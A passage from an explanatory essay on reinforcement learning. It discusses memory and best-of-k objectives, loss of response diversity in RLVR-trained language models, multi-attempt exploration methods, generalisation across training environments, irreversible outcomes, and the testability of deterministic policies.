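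Some best-of-k problems require memory, even in a fully known environment. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study max@k, which scores an agent by its highest return in k attempts. This score isn't a plain sum of rewards, so the classical theorem doesn't apply. In a version of their example, the agent has two attempts. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.9, a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.25, and both otherwise give nothing.

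If the agent can't use the result of its first attempt, it should take each action once, for an expected score of 0.5875. An agent with memory should start with the safe action, then gamble if that succeeds and play safe again if it doesn't. Its expected score is 0.6075. Poiani and colleagues prove that in some environments the best policy with memory scores at least 1.24 times as much as the best one without, minus a term that shrinks as k grows. The policy without memory can still depend on the attempt number.

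To achieve this, the agent doesn't need the whole history, only the current state, which attempt it is on, its best return from earlier attempts and its total reward so far in the current one. But learning a near-optimal policy takes about k times as much data as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The example depends on graded rewards. If an attempt either succeeds or fails and the agent knows the environment, it learns nothing new from a failure and should repeat whatever has the best chance of success. On a maths problem, trying a different answer after a failure is useful because the model doesn't know the correct one.

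### Loss of diversity during training

Training a model to succeed in a single attempt tends to make its responses more alike. Suppose a model gives one correct response with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.1, and is otherwise wrong. A basic policy-gradient step raises the score behind each correct response in proportion to π(1 − J), where π is that response's probability and J is the total probability of success. The steps are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the more common response pulls further ahead, although both earn the same reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO inevitably loses diversity in this way in a simple choice problem.

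Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 20 epochs of training on a set of maths problems. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most of the later training was on problems the model could already solve.

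After training, the model could solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number that it had solved before. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no correct response in eight tries, pass@256 rose above its original level on difficult test sets. With no correct response to reinforce, such an update can only make the sampled wrong responses less likely, much as an agent using process of elimination rules out a label that has failed.

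*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) provides the closest parallel to an agent that keeps naming the wrong garment. It compared the final answers in 256 responses to each question. After training, the answers varied less at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never got right. On hard questions the model often repeated the same wrong answer, so it was less likely to give an occasional correct one.

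*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of this kind, and pass@k usually rose along with pass@1. However, its comparisons used at most ten attempts. A model can improve its pass@10 and still lose rare solutions that would appear only in hundreds of attempts, so these results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity more than higher accuracy requires. In the AIME experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, GRPO raised the success rate of a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the number of different openings in 16 responses fell from 15.6 to 3.2. The researchers then let the original model write the text, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This combination solved 18.4% of the problems in one attempt. Over 256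 attempts it solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. It requires more computation because both models have to run at every step.

### Training models to explore across attempts

A more direct remedy is to show the model its failed attempts and train it to do better on the next. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) aims to minimise the expected number of failed attempts before a success, which is the objective of the image-guessing game at γ = 1. If a response is wrong, the program adds it to the text, with a note that it is wrong and a request for a different one. ReAPO credits each attempt separately, so a successful retry doesn't reward the earlier mistake.

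In practice ReAPO allowed two attempts. During training, the share of second answers that repeated the failed first one quickly fell to almost zero. The 4-billion-parameter model also became better at first attempts, averaging 31.0% on seven test sets, compared with 28.8% after GRPO. In a test with a smaller model, GRPO still scored lower than ReAPO even with double the number of independent responses. These scores come from single responses without feedback, so they show that retries help during training but don't measure how well the model recovers from mistakes on new problems.

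*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured success over several attempts. Its method, LaMer, gives an agent up to three episodes at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Rewards in later episodes also count towards the credit for earlier actions, so an early action can be rewarded for revealing information that helps later. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method tested, by the percentage of tasks solved.

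| Task | GiGPO: 1 attempt | GiGPO: 3 attempts | LaMer: 1 attempt | LaMer: 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

The ordinary agent gained very little from two extra attempts. LaMer gained much more, but its first attempt was worse in MineSweeper and Webshop, as we would expect if it gives up some immediate success for information. How much it should give up depends on how the developer scores it. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the reward from the final episode as the objective, so the agent isn't penalised for exploring in earlier episodes.

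In a text-based simulation, LaMer also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on kinds of household task that were not in the training set. On tasks that involved cooling an object before putting it away, it succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks with two objects to move, it succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.0%.

In all three games in the table, LaMer did better when the agent kept only its written reflections than when it also kept a full record of its earlier moves. In MineSweeper, success after three attempts was 80.5% with reflections alone and 74.4% with both. Training took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning because the attempts had to run one after another.

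## When a deterministic, memoryless policy is good enough

Memory can slow training, and acting at random sometimes makes an agent get wrong what it could have got right. In many tasks a designer can do without both, because the agent either has no chance to repeat a mistake or seldom makes one.

### One attempt

Suppose the guessing game ended after a single guess. An agent that names label y with probability π(y), and believes with probability p(y) that y is the true label, expects to be right with probability

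Σ π(y) p(y).

The agent's chance of naming the right label is an average of its beliefs, weighted by how often it picks each label, so it can't exceed the largest belief. If the agent's beliefs are 0.7 for "coat" and 0.2 and 0.1 for two other labels, always naming "coat" is right 70% of the time, while drawing labels in proportion to its beliefs is right 54% of the time. Memory can't help either, because the episode ends before the agent has anything to remember.

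Ordinary image classification is this one-guess game, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that a limited training set doesn't change the best strategy. That strategy is to give one fixed answer, which is the most likely one only if all mistakes are equally bad. A forager who is 95% sure that a mushroom is edible should leave it alone, because poisoning is far worse than a missed meal.

An episode can also have many steps but offer only one attempt at each decision. In the Procgen game FruitBot, the screen scrolls as a robot steers through gaps in the walls, so it never faces the same wall twice. In all six training runs, Keshari's agents scored higher in this game when they always took the most probable action than when they sampled. Sampling scored clearly higher in Miner, CoinRun and Heist, where the player can stand still or go back and forth. This suggests that the chance to retry may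 matter, but StarPilot also scrolls and showed no clear difference.

### Environments that agree

If one policy is optimal in every environment the posterior allows, the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in. For example, if all ten labelling functions the posterior allows call a picture a coat, "coat" is the right answer.

A deterministic, memoryless policy is also good enough if it is nearly optimal in every possible environment. If its return is within ε of the best possible in each one, no other policy, even one with memory, can beat it by more than ε on average, because none can exceed the best possible return in any environment.

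A policy that is optimal only in most environments has no such guarantee. If the other environments have a total probability of δ and the policy loses at most L in each, its expected shortfall can be as large as δL. For a garment that is 99% likely to be a coat, always naming "coat" falls short by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points. In the stay-or-switch example, where the agent is also 99% sure, always switching falls short by 19.9 points at γ = 0.9. A designer therefore can't use the agent's confidence alone to judge whether a fixed policy is safe.

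An extra input can sometimes create agreement. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained a simulated wheeled robot that senses walls with a laser scanner. The basic policy saw only the three latest scans, so it had almost no memory. Other versions had a recurrent memory, directions from a route planner with a map of the area, or both. The researchers ran every policy deterministically on 1,000 maps of each type, with these success rates:

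| Policy | Open areas with obstacles | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.7% | 70.3% |
| With memory | 98.7% | 81.0% |
| With directions | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| With memory and directions | 98.9% | 97.0% |

In open areas, the basic policy was good enough. In mazes, adding memory prevented about a third of its failures, and giving the robot directions prevented nearly all of them. Following the directions works in any maze, so the robot doesn't have to remember which corridors it has tried, but someone has to map the maze first.

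Jestel and colleagues also put a real robot in a maze-like room without giving it directions. Without recurrent memory, it drove into a dead end, came out and drove into the same one again. With memory, it entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another and then went to the goal. This was a demonstration and not a measured success rate, but returning to the same dead end is the failure the theory predicts.

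### More training environments

More training data rules out more of the environments that differ from the true one, so the remaining environments tend to agree. Suppose a labelling function is wrong about 1% of pictures. The probability that it fits n randomly chosen training pictures is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 pictures and 0.004% for 1,000. The functions that fit a large training set therefore tend to agree on most new pictures.

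If the agent's first guess is wrong on a fraction e of new pictures, repeating it loses 20e points on average, while process of elimination loses between e and 9e. The difference is at most 1.9 points when e is 10% and 0.19 when e is 1%. More data lowers e, so the choice of policy matters less on average, but an agent that repeats itself still loses 20 points whenever its first guess is wrong.

Cobbe and colleagues (2018) used CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs to generalise. They also tested agents with memory in RandomMazes, where an agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around it. The table gives the share of levels solved.

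| Training levels | CoinRun: training | CoinRun: new | RandomMazes: training | RandomMazes: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

In CoinRun, the gap between training and test performance had almost closed by 16,000 training levels, while RandomMazes needed 64,000 to 128,000. Network size also matters, since a smaller network solved only 90% of new CoinRun levels even with an unlimited supply of training levels.

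Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance across Procgen's 16 games. Agents without memory did about as well as recurrent ones, but the researchers had designed the games to need little memory. According to Keshari's audit, their code also samples actions at test time, so these results support memoryless policies more than deterministic ones.

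Recent work uses far more variety. For language models, an "environment" often means a kind of problem, such as sorting or Sudoku, with a program that generates endless examples and checks the answers. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 such environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models became more accurate with each increase. A single environment supplies unlimited problems, so the gain came from variety, not the amount of data.

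The gains from adding training environments can be small, however. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training on 50 environments raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.2 to 50.2, and using 300 raised it only to 50.4. Combining the 300 into composite problems raised it to 51.9, so new combinations helped more than extra separate environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns for agents that use software tools, because performance improved more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten.

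The largest experiment used *Kinetix* (2024), a collection of two-dimensional physics tasks with a random level generator. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues ran over a million environments at once, nearly all different, for up to a trillion steps. Scores on a fixed random sample of tasks kept rising, whereas scores in the earlier set-up, which had 512 times fewer environments, levelled off and then declined. Beukman and colleagues attribute the difference largely to smaller and more reliable updates, so the result doesn't show how much the variety of environments contributed.

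Few designers outside simulation can supply so many environments. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that didn't plan could match one that did only if every training episode was a new task. With less data, a better way of acting can still help, although in the APE-V maze experiment, increasing the number of mazes from 200 to 1,000 helped much more than adaptation did.

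Even an endless supply of training environments helps only if it includes the kinds the policy will face. Jestel and colleagues trained one robot solely on constantly changing open areas. It succeeded on 99.5% of new maps of that type but only 3.3% of mazes, where it nearly always hit a wall. A collision ended the episode, so remembering the collision would not have helped.

### States that record failure

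If an agent puts a chalk mark on every locked door it tries, the policy "try the most likely unmarked door" is deterministic and memoryless, and it works by process of elimination.

In the guessing game, a designer can get the same effect by making the state a pair (x, F), where x is the picture and F is the set of labels that have failed. A wrong guess y moves the agent from (x, F) to (x, F ∪ {y}), and the policy names the most likely label outside F. Any history-dependent policy becomes memoryless if the state includes the whole history, but the number of states grows quickly, so it is better to record only what the policy needs. With ten labels, F has 1,023 possible values before the game is won, while the failed guesses can form over six million ordered lists, even without repeats.

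In CoinRun, for example, the agent needs to know its speed, which a still image doesn't show, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the corner of the image to indicate it. Agents that instead inferred speed from several frames or with a recurrent memory learned more slowly and generalised less well.

A record of failures, F, helps only if training teaches the agent to use it. Each training picture has the same label whatever F contains, so a network can label them all correctly while ignoring F. Once it does, it no longer meets states in which a guess has failed. On a new picture, it may therefore ignore F and repeat a wrong guess.

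The agent therefore has to practise on pictures it can still get wrong. A designer could train a classifier on half the pictures, then let the agent play each of the others once, using the classifier's probabilities. Some pictures might be rated 70% coat, 20% shirt and 10% pullover. If those probabilities are accurate, guessing "coat" fails on 30% of these pictures. Two-thirds of the failures are shirts, so training now rewards the agent for trying "shirt" next.

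Zeng and colleagues make problems harder once the model solves 90% of the hardest ones so far, so that it still fails at some. With a fixed set of easy problems, the model eventually solved them all and stopped learning. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models over several episodes of the same task, with their earlier attempts in the context. It trains them on games including Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests them on games including Mastermind and Maze. The two sets differ so much that a fixed strategy doesn't carry over, so the model has to learn from its own attempts.

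### Mistakes that can't be undone

The argument for memory assumes that the agent can use what it learns from a failure. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that the agent can't leave and that doesn't contain the goal. An agent that enters such a set can no longer reach the goal, even if it knows exactly what went wrong.

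A small change to the stay-or-switch example shows the effect. In the original, an agent with memory could switch once and stop if it was in environment B. Now suppose that switching in B jams the switch, so the agent loses 199 points at every later step too. The expected return from switching is then

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,990 = −10,

while staying returns 0. The best policy of any kind is now to stay forever, which is deterministic and memoryless. The case for pessimism in offline learning is strongest in situations like this.

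A cautious agent has to consider the range of possible outcomes, not just the average. Suppose a push moves a cup either 0 or 20 centimetres, with equal odds, and the edge of the table is 15 centimetres away. The average distance, 10 centimetres, would leave the cup on the table, but half of all pushes knock it off. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* proves that a planner that knows only the average future can't avoid irreversible outcomes.

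Another option is to ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that nearly all learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error, whereas a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. It proposes an agent that consults a supervisor in unfamiliar situations and gradually needs less help. Within one episode, "ask if this state is unfamiliar" can be a deterministic, memoryless rule. But the agent has to recognise unfamiliar states, and a network that confidently misreads a new maze may fail to do so.

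*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) requires the total chance of catastrophe for such agents to go to zero, not just the average chance per step. If the expected number of catastrophes in T steps is √T, the average per step shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the expected number in 10,000 steps is still 100.

Random actions are especially risky when mistakes are fatal. With a 0.1% chance of a fatal random move at each step, an agent survives 500 steps only 61% of the time. Even so, sampling did much better in CoinRun and Miner, where one wrong move can kill the player. Getting stuck was probably a bigger problem for those half-trained agents than dying from a random move.

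### The value of predictable behaviour

Deterministic policies are also easier to test. If the environment is deterministic too, one run shows what the agent will always do from a given starting point. A randomised policy may pass many tests and then fail. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Deterministic policies can also be easier to read, which is why Kohler and colleagues wanted them for their decision trees.

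This is a good argument against randomness but a weaker one against memory, because process of elimination is just as predictable as repeating one guess. A tester has to check what the agent does after each failure, but the order of guesses is fixed, so there are at most ten situations to check per picture.

A deterministic, memoryless policy has the advantage that its endless loops are easy to detect. If the environment has no chance events, an agent that returns to an earlier state is stuck, so a simple monitor can stop it and call a person without interrupting any run that would have succeeded. In the guessing game, this would limit the loss to 1 point instead of 20, provided the person knows the right label.
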